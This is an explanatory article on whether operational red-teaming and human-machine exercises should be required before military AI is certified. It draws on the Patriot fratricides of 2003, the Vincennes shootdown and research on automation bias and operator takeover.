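# Operational red-teaming and human-machine exercises as a certification requirement for military AI

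## What is tested, and what does certification mean?

Operational red-teaming and human-machine exercises are methods of testing a military AI system together with the people who will use it. In a human-machine exercise, operators carry out a realistic mission with the system while testers degrade its sensors, feed it false data and limit the time for decisions. An operational red team plays the adversary and attacks the whole fielded system, including its sensors, software, network and people. Armed forces have long tested weapons with ordinary users before buying them in quantity, and some of that practice already extends to AI. People still dispute whether such testing should be required before a military AI system enters service, and what one could conclude from a pass.

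### A crew, a label and a few seconds

In a hypothetical case, two operators are guarding an airfield against small drones. A radar and a camera pick up a flying object, and software compares it with patterns from earlier recordings and labels it "hostile" on their screen. The operators can jam the object, shoot it down or hold fire. If the label is right and they hesitate, a drone reaches the parked aircraft, but if it is wrong and they shoot, they may bring down a friendly drone or somebody's light aeroplane. American bases now face a version of this problem. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) described a recent surge of unauthorised drone flights over them.

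The human-machine team is the operators and the software together. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) defines teaming as a partnership of humans and machines in pursuit of a shared objective. The term need not imply, for testing, that software has objectives. In a test, the team is the unit whose performance is assessed, in this case by whether the crew stopped the right object in time and left the others alone.

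The decision window is the time between the machine's recommendation and the moment when a human can no longer change the outcome. It closes when the drone arrives, or earlier if the crew launch an interceptor that nobody can recall. Inside that window the crew may show automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's advice, or on the absence of an alert, instead of checking other evidence. A crew that has stopped watching the sky because there was no alert will miss whatever the software misses.

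Testers hope to see appropriate reliance, which means that the crew accept the machine's advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. If the software makes no mistakes during the test, testers cannot tell whether the crew would have caught one. They can therefore deliberately insert a wrong machine output, called a seeded error. A tabletop exercise cannot do this in the same way, because it is a guided discussion in which participants say what they would do but operate nothing.

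Any result applies only within the system's operating envelope, which is the set of missions, environments and conditions for which an authority has tested and approved the system. For example, the envelope might include single quadcopters over flat ground in daylight but not a swarm at night in snow.

### Why the stressors arrive together

Degraded input is sensor or network data that weather, damage, jamming or delay has made worse, without an attempt to mislead. Rain on a camera lens is one example. Jamming counts as degradation even though an enemy does it, because it makes the operator's data poor rather than false. Adversarial input is data, or a physical object, that an opponent has shaped to make the system or its operator err, such as a drone that flies like a gull or broadcasts a friendly aircraft's identity code. An operator can usually see that a picture is noisy, but a good deception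 looks like a clean picture of something else.

The remaining stressor is a short decision window, which degraded input tends to produce. If a drone flies at 20 metres a second, a radar that detects it at 2 kilometres gives the crew 100 seconds to decide. If rain or jamming cuts the detection range to 500 metres, they have 25 seconds and a worse radar picture. An opponent who can jam the radar also has good reason to send the decoys during the jamming.

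*DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), the main American policy on operational testing, defines a "contested environment" as one where, among other things, enemy activity may "degrade, deny, deceive, or destroy" friendly capabilities. The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons had already named human error, failures of human-machine interaction, degraded communications and enemy cyber attack as causes of unintended engagements, the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time. A test that applies jamming one day and decoys the next covers these conditions separately, but it omits the case where they occur together, when the crew most need the software and are least able to check it.

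### The system, the crew and the pairing

Certification is a formal finding by an authorised body that a system, a crew or the two together met stated criteria under stated conditions. A certificate in the counter-drone post could therefore mean different things, depending on whether the system, the crew or both were tested, and on the criteria and conditions used.

A certificate might cover the system alone, in which case testers would run the software on recorded or live flights and compute measures such as recall, the share of hostile drones that it labels hostile, and precision, the share of its "hostile" labels that are correct. A crew certificate would state that the operators know the rules for opening fire, can read the radar and can work the jammer. A certificate for the crew and software together would state that crews with this training, using this version of the software, made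 good enough decisions under the stated conditions.

The separate scores of the software and the crew do not determine how well they perform together, even when both are good. In an invented example, 100 objects cross the airfield. The software alone labels 95 correctly, and the crew alone judge 90 correctly. If they never err on the same object, they disagree about 15, and the pair's score can range from 85, if the crew always choose the wrong judgement, to 100, if they always choose the right one. If the software's five errors are instead among the crew's ten, the pair cannot get more than 95 right, although the separate scores are the same. Even the lower figure of 85 assumes that the crew look as carefully at each object when the software has labelled it as they do without the software, and automation bias is a reason to doubt that.

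Testing experts have reached the same view, though from judgement rather than measurement. The University of Maryland's Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security (ARLIS) held a workshop on the subject in January 2021. Its report, *Should you Rely on That AI?*, warns that methods which measure only the machine's speed and performance will fall short, because the operator is part of the system. Participants complained that developers often treat the human as an afterthought. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, likewise cautioned that technical measures may not correlate directly with operational performance. These judgements are consistent with the Department of Defense instruction, which defines "operational effectiveness" as the degree to which the *unit equipped with the system* can carry out its missions. By that definition, a system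 that works in the laboratory has no operational effectiveness until someone is using it.

Some important questions can be answered only by testing the crew and the system together, not by testing the software alone or examining the crew in a classroom. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets out operational testing for AI-enabled and autonomous systems, requires testers to examine whether users can predict and interpret the system's actions, including when it leaves its expected performance envelope. Testers must also examine whether users recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent a bad outcome.

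Test results for a crew and its software can also go out of date. Crews rotate, and an update can change which objects the software misidentifies, so operators may keep relying on it where it has got worse or doubting it where it has improved. A certificate that records neither the software version nor the crew's training is hard to interpret six months later.

### Who runs the tests, and when

A developmental test looks for faults during development and checks that a system meets its specification. The contractor and the government office managing the programme normally run it. Guidance comes from the Pentagon's research and engineering side and includes the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025). A developmental test of the counter-drone software might check that it detects a quadcopter of a given size at a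 given range, with engineers operating it.

In an operational test, typical users carry out realistic missions with the system against a realistic opponent. The American statute that ARLIS quotes specifies "typical military users", which rules out a hand-picked crew of the manufacturer's best demonstrators. Each military department has an independent operational test agency that reports directly to the head of the service. The Department of Defense instruction allows the contractor's employees to take part only in the roles they would have in a real deployment.

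Operational testing happens in stages. An early assessment may rely on documents, simulations and developmental data, while a later one can use prototypes. In the initial operational test, trained operators use equipment and software representative of what the force will field, under realistic combat conditions. Follow-on tests examine later modifications, new threats or a drop in performance.

Testers may examine an AI model by itself, but they must also examine it inside the larger system, including how it interacts with the human-machine team. The Department of Defense manual also provides for an independent set of test data, which testers keep from the developers so that they can't tune the software to the test.

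Red-teaming can happen at any of these stages. During development, a red team may attack only the model, for instance with altered images. An *operational* red team needs the crew at their consoles and the network running, so it belongs with operational testing and with repeat tests after fielding, when opponents have learned new methods. Its members usually come from a military unit or contractor outside the programme, since people who built the system may overlook its weaknesses. The manual requires survivability and lethality testing to include "evasion", which it defines as a deliberate attempt to manipulate or deceive an AI system, though it does not use the phrase "operational red team".

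The division of labour may be changing. On 30 September 2026, US defence secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a reorganisation of the Pentagon's work on autonomous systems. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* identifies a joint task force for autonomous warfare as the organisation to watch for operational testing, training and deployment. If one organisation handles all three, testers could work more closely with real users, but there could also be less separation between the people who test a system and those with a stake in deploying it.

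### From a test result to a fielding decision

Testing produces observations, for example that on run 14 the crew shot down a friendly drone nine seconds after the label appeared. Evaluation is judging what the observations mean, such as whether run 14 was an anomaly or a sign that crews do not check labels in rain. Certification is a formal finding on whether the evaluated performance meets the criteria. The fielding decision is whether to put the system into service after weighing the test results against need, cost and time.

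American policy separates testing from certification. The Department of Defense instruction covers certifications in their own paragraph, with safety, airworthiness, interoperability and nuclear certification as examples. The programme manager determines which ones a system needs. None of the four examples concerns how well a crew and its software decide together. An operational test would examine that, but officials use its report to inform their decision, and the report is not itself a certificate.

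Approval of counter-drone equipment depends on much more than test results. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memorandum of 28 September 2026 in which Hegseth told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment. Where testing indicates low or manageable risk, officials are to issue interim, conditional or time-limited approvals while the longer paperwork continues. Vincent reported that in the corrected version of 5 November, Hegseth told officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". This approach is defensible, because an airfield under nightly drone flights cannot wait for a perfect test. But such an approval means that somebody judged the risk worth taking, and it should not later be treated as evidence that the crew and the software performed well.

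Two other principles in the September memorandum are relevant to the pairing, and they are in tension. ExecutiveGov reported that acquiring, testing or delivering equipment counts as success only if operators can use it lawfully and safely, with the right training and permissions. Yet approving officials must reuse another service's existing clearances and test results for the same threat. Radar range measurements transfer easily from one base to another, but findings about how crews handle wrong labels transfer only if the receiving crews have similar training and a similar amount of time to decide.

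### The assurance case

An assurance case is a set of claims about a system, the evidence for them, and the argument that links the two. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, most of whom work in the Pentagon's AI office, propose organising the approval of military AI around such cases. For the counter-drone crew a very small one would have three lines:

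- Claim: inside the approved operating envelope, a trained crew using version 4 of the software rejects wrong "hostile" labels before the decision window closes, at least as often as the requirement demands.
- Evidence: records of an operational test in which ordinary crews met seeded errors during jamming, with an opposing team flying decoys and the clock running.
- Argument: the crews, software version, jamming and time limits in the test resembled those at the airfield closely enough for the results to carry over.

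The case for certification depends mostly on the argument linking the test records to the claim. The records may be accurate and the claim still false, because the test crews expected trick labels and looked harder than usual, or because the airfield has since installed version 5. Writing the argument down lets sceptics challenge specific points.

It also brings together evidence that separate offices would otherwise hold. Kapusta and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a penetration-testing team looks for familiar software weaknesses but doesn't check whether slightly altered sensor data could make the model misclassify. A safety board confirms that a robot's mechanical parts are reliable but doesn't consider that the same false data could send it somewhere dangerous. Both reviews can end in a pass while the whole system remains vulnerable. The same could happen at a counter-drone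 post if one office cleared the network, another the gun and a third the crew. Kapusta and colleagues ask for sufficient confidence that the risks are acceptable within a defined scope, and for revalidation as the system or its surroundings change.

### Weapons and advisers

Systems that apply the same "hostile" label can fall into different legal categories. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reports that the Pentagon defines a weapon as autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets without further operator input. This includes operator-supervised weapons, which a human can override but need not command. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. If the airfield's gun fires unless the crew stop it, it is an operator-supervised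 autonomous weapon. If it waits for the crew to choose the target, it is semi-autonomous. If the software only colours a dot on a map and the crew radio a separate gun team, it is decision-support software, which advises people and controls no weapon.

Even specialists misunderstand what the policy requires. In February 2021 a colonel in the Pentagon's counter-drone office said that policy required a human to authorise each engagement. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* stated flatly that it did not. Horowitz (2025) was still rebutting the same belief in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

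The distinction matters for certification because rules often apply to the weapon. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, according to the scope statement reproduced by GlobalSpec, a standards catalogue. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* finds it unclear where the directive would place AI agents that gather data and propose courses of action to commanders. In June 2026 the Pentagon announced AI-enabled tools for battle management, decision support and targeting, and an official stressed that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. That assurance is weaker than it sounds, because a crew may have as few seconds to reject a wrong label from an advisory tool as from a supervised weapon.

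The US Department of Defense's testing manual has a wider scope than the weapons directive, covering AI-enabled software of any kind that the department acquires through its formal channels. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, as the drone classifier might. It expressly excludes generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, until test procedures for them mature. The manual would therefore cover the drone label but not a chatbot advising the base commander on how to respond to the drone.

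## What do past accidents show?

Official inquiries have examined real crews who faced the same choice as the invented airfield crew and got it wrong. Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. Both systems used software that followed rules engineers had written rather than learning from examples, but their operators had much the same task as the airfield crew, judging a computer's picture of the sky in limited time.

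### The Tornado

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado began descending towards its base in Kuwait. It was following the published speed and height for returning aircraft, but it was not answering IFF (identification friend or foe) signals, which a ground station sends by radio and a friendly aircraft replies to with a code. The RAF board of inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), thought the most likely reason was a power failure of a kind that might show no warning in the cockpit.

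Patriot's computer classified objects by their flight profile and other characteristics, including a missing IFF reply. Its criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's own signal, were very broad because they covered the many types worldwide. A descending Tornado that gave no IFF reply met these criteria. The Patriot crew's screen showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them, and they got no answer to their IFF query. They fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed. The Ministry of Defence's *Operations in Iraq* (2003) names the two men killed as the pilot, Kevin Main, and the navigator, David Williams.

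The crew also lacked information that could have corrected what the screen showed. Their communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so they contacted their battalion through a neighbouring battery's radio. They could query the encrypted IFF mode but had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, the unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used.

The sources disagree about how long the crew had to decide whether to fire. The RAF board put it at about one minute. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who studied the shootdowns for the US Army, put it at less than ten seconds in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007). MANPRINT is the Army's programme for fitting equipment and soldiers to each other. The two estimates may be measured from different moments. The board's estimate is better supported, because the board had the aircraft's data recorder and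 witness statements from both countries. The board also found that if the crew had held fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), batteries stayed in automatic mode, in which Patriot fires unless an operator stops it, but kept their launchers on standby so that it could not fire. On 2 April, radar interference produced a track of a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at the battalion command post ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare for a launch, but because the batteries were in automatic mode, the order triggered one. The interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed.

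US Central Command's summary of its investigation, as reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), gives a different account. Operators at two batteries and the command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile, and each site's report made the others more confident. The centre then ordered the launch of two missiles. The summary did not explain why the plane's radar track looked like that of a much faster missile. Neither account states how much time the operators had to decide, although only seconds separated the two batteries' detections.

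The difference matters to test designers. In Central Command's version, people decided to fire based on a wrong identification, whereas in Hawley's, the tactical director did not know, or had forgotten, what the order would do in automatic mode.

### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats when an Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport shared by civil and military aircraft, and headed towards the ship. The *Vincennes* shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

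The ship's Aegis system, which combined a powerful radar with computers and missiles, had collected accurate data. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, confirmed this in his endorsement of the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). The airliner was above 13,000 feet when the ship fired. *The Fog of War*, a Navy history by Cox (2018), reports that it was climbing and transmitting only a civilian IFF code. The crew, however, believed that an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending to attack them.

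The F-14 label came from an operator, because Aegis could not identify aircraft types. He had set his IFF equipment to pick up signals from the distance of the airport and did not adjust it as the airliner flew on. He picked up a military code, most likely from an F-14 on the ground, and announced that the contact was an F-14. A sailor checked the airline timetable in a dark control room but missed the flight, which was 27 minutes late and crossed a time zone.

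Crowe wrote that the mistaken report of falling altitude came 20 to 30 seconds before the decision to fire. Captain William Rogers had asked about track 4474, the number he had for the airliner. By then, Cox writes, the computer had given the airliner another ship's track number and reassigned 4474 to an American jet descending towards its carrier, so the answer, "descending", described the jet. Crowe called the altitude mistake the most puzzling of all and wrote that the investigation had not satisfactorily explained it.

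Rogers had less than five minutes to decide, and in that time a gun jammed and a violent turn sent loose objects flying across the control room. On the nearby frigate *Sides*, Commander David Carlson saw that the contact was climbing steadily, with no fighter radar signals, and concluded that it was an airliner. He did not pass this on, because he assumed that Aegis gave the *Vincennes* a better picture than his own.

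### What testing could have found

Patriot would have passed a test against missiles alone. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, found that the batteries had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas, with eight clear successes and one probable success. But by Hawley's count, 2 of the 11 American Patriot engagements (18 per cent) hit friendly aircraft. Those two losses were about 0.005 per cent of some 41,000 coalition flights, so a test with a few dozen friendly aircraft chosen at random would almost certainly have produced no accident. Testers would have had to choose difficult cases on purpose.

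| Condition on the day | Why a benign test would miss it | What a stressed exercise could do |
|---|---|---|
| The Tornado did not answer IFF | Friendly aircraft all reply | Send a silent friendly aircraft down towards the battery |
| The battery lacked radios and Mode 1 codes | Testers provide a full set of equipment | Withhold both and keep the clock running |
| Readying launchers in automatic mode caused a launch | Each post follows its own procedure correctly | Give the command post and batteries the same false track |
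| A track number moved to another aircraft | One ship follows one aircraft | Reassign a number during a gun battle, then have the captain ask for an altitude |

An exercise could have shown how a crew responds when a friendly aircraft does not identify itself, though it would not have found the fault in that Tornado.

Operational tests had shown that Patriot's software could misclassify aircraft, Hawley reports, but developers did not fully correct the problem and the warnings never reached crew training. The Army assumed that operators would compensate and did not test that assumption. The Defense Science Board found that the encrypted IFF mode had performed poorly in many training exercises, and it was puzzled that nobody had made sure it was fixed. In both cases the tests found the fault but the institution failed to fix it, which is one reason why Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide*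 (2025) cites the Tornado in calling for red teams with authority to block deployment.

### Certified crews and rote drills

The Army already required each Patriot crew to earn certification before joining its unit's rotation of operational crews. Evaluators checked that crews performed set drills and procedures correctly, but this did not establish whether soldiers would notice when the computer was wrong.

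Hawley argues that getting crews certified became the goal, and that the skill certification was supposed to indicate suffered as a result. Instructors taught crews to fight air battles much as they taught them to set up the launcher. Drill works for setting up the launcher because the same steps in the same order give the right result every time, but two ambiguous radar tracks that look alike may need different responses. Crews who performed the drills well took this as proof that they were ready for combat, and so did their commanders.

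The Army's own board of inquiry made the same criticism, contrasting "rote drills" with "high-level judgment", and considered Patriot too lethal for crews with such limited training. Training had also narrowed. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills needed to track other aircraft had "atrophied". The RAF board described the crew that shot down the Tornado as fully trained, but said their training covered generic threats and gave too little attention to false alarms.

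The Defense Science Board concluded that Patriot's largely automatic operation, and training that taught operators to trust the software, suited heavy missile attacks but were a poor match for a sky full of friendly aircraft. It recommended more operator control, with changes to software, displays and training to support it. In an unclassified extract from its full report, which Hawley reproduces, the Board also asked for training on "confusing and complex scenarios that contain unbriefed surprises". If crew certification had required such scenarios, it would have been much harder to pass by repetition.

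### What changed

The Air Force responded to the F/A-18 loss by immediately withdrawing Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Hawley observes that this in effect removed Patriot from the fight, since a ballistic missile can arrive before a crew gets permission to fire.

Longer-term changes were mixed. A U.S. Army (2004) statement reported changes to hardware, software and tactics. The Army accepted that the system could be wrong, added oversight of firing decisions, put incidents like those of 2003 into training and taught operators to question the computer's classification. But in 2017 Hawley wrote that training was not much longer, that soldiers still left the job before they became proficient, and that similar errors still occurred in operational tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

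A repair can pass a test without fixing the problem, as the Army's test of new Patriot software shows. The Army wrote the software to correct the 2003 problems, and a unit trained until the summer of 2006 to test it. Hawley reports that the soldiers completed the scheduled training without reaching the performance standards, and that planners rescripted events to work around their weaknesses. Simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft were still frequent. The request to release the software mostly left out the human-performance problems. The Army's independent evaluator could require a programme manager to plan repairs for faulty equipment, but could not require a repair plan from the commands responsible for training. Hawley borrows the Government Accountability Office's term "hollow test" for an event that meets a testing requirement but adds no knowledge about the system.

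In its review of tests from 2004 and 2005, the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, asked for battalion-level simulations that would present Patriot with realistic numbers of targets, including friendly aircraft. After the *Vincennes* case, Crowe recommended showing on the ship's large display whether a contact was climbing or descending. Defence secretary Frank Carlucci announced display changes and psychological testing for Aegis operators.

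Hawley has become less hopeful that better training will be enough. He thinks people are very poor at watching an automated system for hours and then stepping in correctly within a minute, and he is no longer sure what "adequately trained" would mean for that job. If he is right, a demanding certification test might mainly show that few crews can do it, which would still be worth knowing before fielding the system.

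### How much was trust in the machine?

Many of the inquiries' findings point to causes other than automation bias. The RAF board listed eight factors that contributed to the loss of the Tornado, one of which covered both firing doctrine and crew training. The others were the missile classification criteria, the rules of engagement, the battery's isolation, its IFF procedures, the aircraft's IFF fault, airspace planning and misleading instructions to aircrew. A working encrypted IFF reply would have prevented the engagement. Central Command found that the Patriot crew had followed procedures and not been negligent, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). British defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) told Parliament that no single cause was to blame.

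The *Vincennes* fits the idea of automation bias even less well. The ship's system had the correct altitude, and the crew would have done better to rely on it. Crowe argued that the crew's mistakes did not decide the outcome, because the ship would have fired on an unidentified aircraft that came from a military airfield, closed on it and ignored warnings, even without the F-14 label. But Crowe was not a detached judge. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that his first public account had the airliner diving outside its air corridor, whereas the investigation found it climbing inside. Cox gives more weight to Rogers's command, noting that he had taken his ship into Iranian waters against standing orders and that some fellow officers thought his aggressiveness had created the emergency.

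For the Tornado, however, the two explanations can both be true. An IFF reply would have saved the aircraft, and a crew that waited probably would have too. The Army had trained its crews to fire early and trust the system, which removed the last safeguard after the others had failed. But a better-trained crew would still have lacked the codes and the radios, which is a reason to test the equipment and procedures along with the crew. The planners who wrote the return procedures without considering Patriot's position worked elsewhere, so an exercise at one battery would reveal their mistake only if they took part.

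### The 2026 Iran war

Accidents with advanced air defences continue. In December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 and nearly hit another, according to Navy findings reported in The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*.

The public record on the 2026 Iran war is far thinner than the record on Patriot or the *Vincennes*. The gravest known case is a strike that killed an estimated 120 children at an elementary school beside a Revolutionary Guard naval base in Minab. Bloomberg News reported in June 2026 that the Pentagon had announced an investigation, but the report gave no findings. It also stated that the Pentagon had Anthropic's AI tools on its classified networks, including for use in Iran operations. This links AI to the campaign but does not establish whether it had any part in choosing the school as a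 target.

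## How do the three stressors affect people and machines together?

The inquiries into the Patriot and *Vincennes* losses could not establish how much a poor picture of the situation, a wrong identification and a short decision window each contributed, because all three occurred together. Experiments can vary one condition at a time, but those closest to the counter-drone crew's task varied several at once or left one out, and most of the participants were students or members of the public.

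### Degraded input and false confidence

Software that learns from examples is usually less accurate on data that don't resemble those examples. Rain, jamming or a damaged sensor can make the data unlike anything in the training set. The software still produces labels, and the confidence figure beside each label may hardly change.

The US Air Force saw this when it tested an experimental target-recognition program, which Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior intelligence official, described in 2021. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program did well when its sensor viewed one surface-to-surface missile from the side and above. It then received data from a different sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson put its accuracy at "maybe about 25 percent", while its confidence in its answers was 90 per cent.

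The 90 per cent was the program's own confidence score, not an accuracy that the Air Force had measured or expected. Military Times later wrote that the program scored about 25 per cent "in real conditions", but Simpson was describing a test. Simpson left out most of what a tester would want to know, including how many images the program saw and whether the new angle, the new sensor or the larger number of missiles caused the drop. The second sensor's data were unfamiliar but not necessarily noisier than the first's, and Simpson blamed the training data.

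A confidence score can stay high because of the way software calculates it. Many classifiers compute a raw score for each label they know and then convert the scores into percentages that add up to 100. With two labels the formula is:

confidence in "drone" = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

Here *a* is the raw score for "drone", *b* is the raw score for "bird" and *e* is about 2.718. Raw scores of 3.0 and 0.8 give a confidence of 90 per cent. If a stray balloon produces the same raw scores, the screen will again show "drone, 90 per cent", because the formula only compares the known labels with each other and does not measure whether the object resembles the training data. An operator who trusted the figure would expect one label in ten to be wrong, but at the accuracy Simpson described, three in four would be.

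Armed forces find it particularly hard to collect varied training data. They may have plenty of overhead imagery but very little from other angles, and Chinese or Russian missiles are harder to photograph from every side than pedestrians are. Developers increasingly fill the gaps with artificial images made from real ones, which may help a system handle a new viewing angle if developers anticipated it.

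Poor data can also make a label unstable. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) gives the example of a system that shows a green light when a reading is above 50 per cent and a red light otherwise. A reading that hovers around 50 makes the light flicker. At the airfield, rain could make a label jump between "hostile" and "unknown" several times in a few seconds. Engineers can steady the display by requiring the score to move well past the threshold before the label changes, but this also delays correct changes, which matters when the crew have 25 seconds.

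### What a poor picture does to the operator

An operator can respond to an unreliable display in opposite ways. In an air traffic control case invented by Larwood and colleagues, software recommends a landing order, but data at the edge of the software's operating envelope make the recommendation hard to follow. The controller may stop looking at the recommendation, even when it is right, or may accept it without understanding it. Their method finds such risks during design but does not predict which response is more common.

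In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) measured how readily people change their minds when given advice. They surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at a picture of an aircraft and decided whether it belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. In most rounds, they then saw a suggestion from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the suggestion was correct. They also varied whether the adviser was described as extensively tested or still being tested.

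Each participant did five easier rounds and then five harder ones. The time limit was 10 or 7 seconds, and the aircraft's features were partly or entirely obscured. Participants switched in 23 per cent of the rounds where they saw a suggestion. With an AI adviser, the harder rounds raised switching by about 3.5 percentage points.

This is consistent with people relying more on software when they can't see well, but the increase is small and its cause is uncertain. The researchers changed the time limit and the picture together, and the harder rounds always came second, so practice or boredom may also have contributed. Switching also isn't necessarily automation bias, because someone who abandons a wrong answer for a right one has used the software properly.

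### Monitoring, takeover and the first failure

In many military systems the operator's normal job is to watch software work. A crew that identifies aircraft by hand has to query them, compare their heights and follow their tracks. This work maintains what psychologists call situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening, what it means and what will probably happen next. When software does the work, the crew gradually loses that awareness. If the software then fails, the operator must regain it before doing anything useful, which is one reason recovery is slow.

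Researchers have pooled 18 experiments that compared lower and higher degrees of automation. A higher degree meant that the machine did more of the work or took over later steps, such as choosing an action as well as analysing information. Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment and calculated rank correlations, which run from −1 to +1. More automation was associated with better performance while the automation worked (+0.51), but with worse performance when it failed and people had to take over (−0.34), and with lower situation awareness (−0.29).

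The trade-off was steepest where automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. In experiments that included this shift, the correlation between automation and performance after a breakdown was −0.90, but that figure comes from only two experiments. It suggests that the airfield crew may cope better with a failure if their software marks an object "hostile" than if it tells them to shoot. The difference would shrink if the crew came to treat "hostile" as an instruction to shoot.

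*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) reports a similar result from an experiment on simulated weapon release. In one condition, the computer found and identified the target, and the pilot decided whether to release the weapon. Pilots responded faster on a separate monitoring task in this condition than under full automation. Fully manual control produced the largest tracking errors.

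Results from other settings are less consistent. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes mixed findings on partly automated cars. Some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more often when the automation was on, but studies disagree even on whether it changes drivers' workload. Jamieson and Skraaning, who discuss the same 18 experiments on degrees of automation, doubt that such data can predict performance in a complex workplace. Their objection applies to forecasts for a particular air defence crew, but not to the general warning that good performance on ordinary days is weak evidence of good performance after a breakdown.

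Automation bias can lead to errors of omission, where the operator misses a problem because no alert appeared, and errors of commission, where the operator follows wrong advice. The first failure after a long reliable spell is especially dangerous for both, because the crew have seen hundreds of correct labels, had little reward for checking them, and are checking least when it comes. The failure then changes their behaviour. Horowitz and Kahn cite earlier research in which people grew more distrustful of a system after seeing it fail, even if it was normally very reliable. A crew that missed the first wrong label may catch the second and then reject a third label that is correct.

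A test can easily miss this effect because test crews expect trouble. Sherry and Bashatah note in *The Need to Update Design and Certification Performance Standards for Operator Intervention* that a test pilot knows which malfunction is coming and how to respond, whereas an airline pilot on a routine flight expects none. They also cite the loss of Air France 447, where intermittently frozen airspeed sensors gave conflicting readings and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots had to take over at night, in a storm, amid a stream of error messages. The degraded input disabled the automation and also disrupted the instruments the crew needed to recover.

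### Adversarial input: a clear picture and a wrong label

Larwood and colleagues link attacks that deceive software to instability, in which a small change to the input produces a large change in the output. They cite work suggesting that this weakness may be inevitable in modern AI systems. A high confidence score offers no protection, because if an attacker finds an input that gives "friendly" a much larger raw score than "hostile", the formula will convert those scores into a high percentage for "friendly".

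The operator then has a clean picture, a wrong label and no obvious reason to doubt the label. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) studied people in a similar position, although the errors were random rather than planned by an opponent. Participants played a drone operator in a simplified task. In each of 12 trials, they saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, with a symbol on every image marking it as a place with enemies or with civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot gave its opinion, and the participant could change the answer before choosing whether to fire a missile. The robot had said that it could make mistakes. In fact its opinions were random, and it disagreed with the participant half the time.

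| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 from a university sample, in a laboratory | 423, online |
| Accuracy before the robot's opinion | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Changed the identification after disagreement | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Changed the decision on firing after disagreement | 61.9% | 66.7% |

When the robot agreed with them, participants kept their answer about 98 per cent of the time. In the second experiment, they did worse than chance after the robot disagreed. In the first experiment, whether the robot was in the room or on a screen made no measurable difference.

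Horowitz and Kahn's 23 per cent is not directly comparable with these much higher rates because it includes rounds in which the adviser agreed with the participant. If the adviser disagreed half the time and nobody switched after agreement, the rate after a disagreement would be about 46 per cent. The different tasks could explain the remaining gap, since Holbrook's participants were relying on a memory of something they had seen for less than a second.

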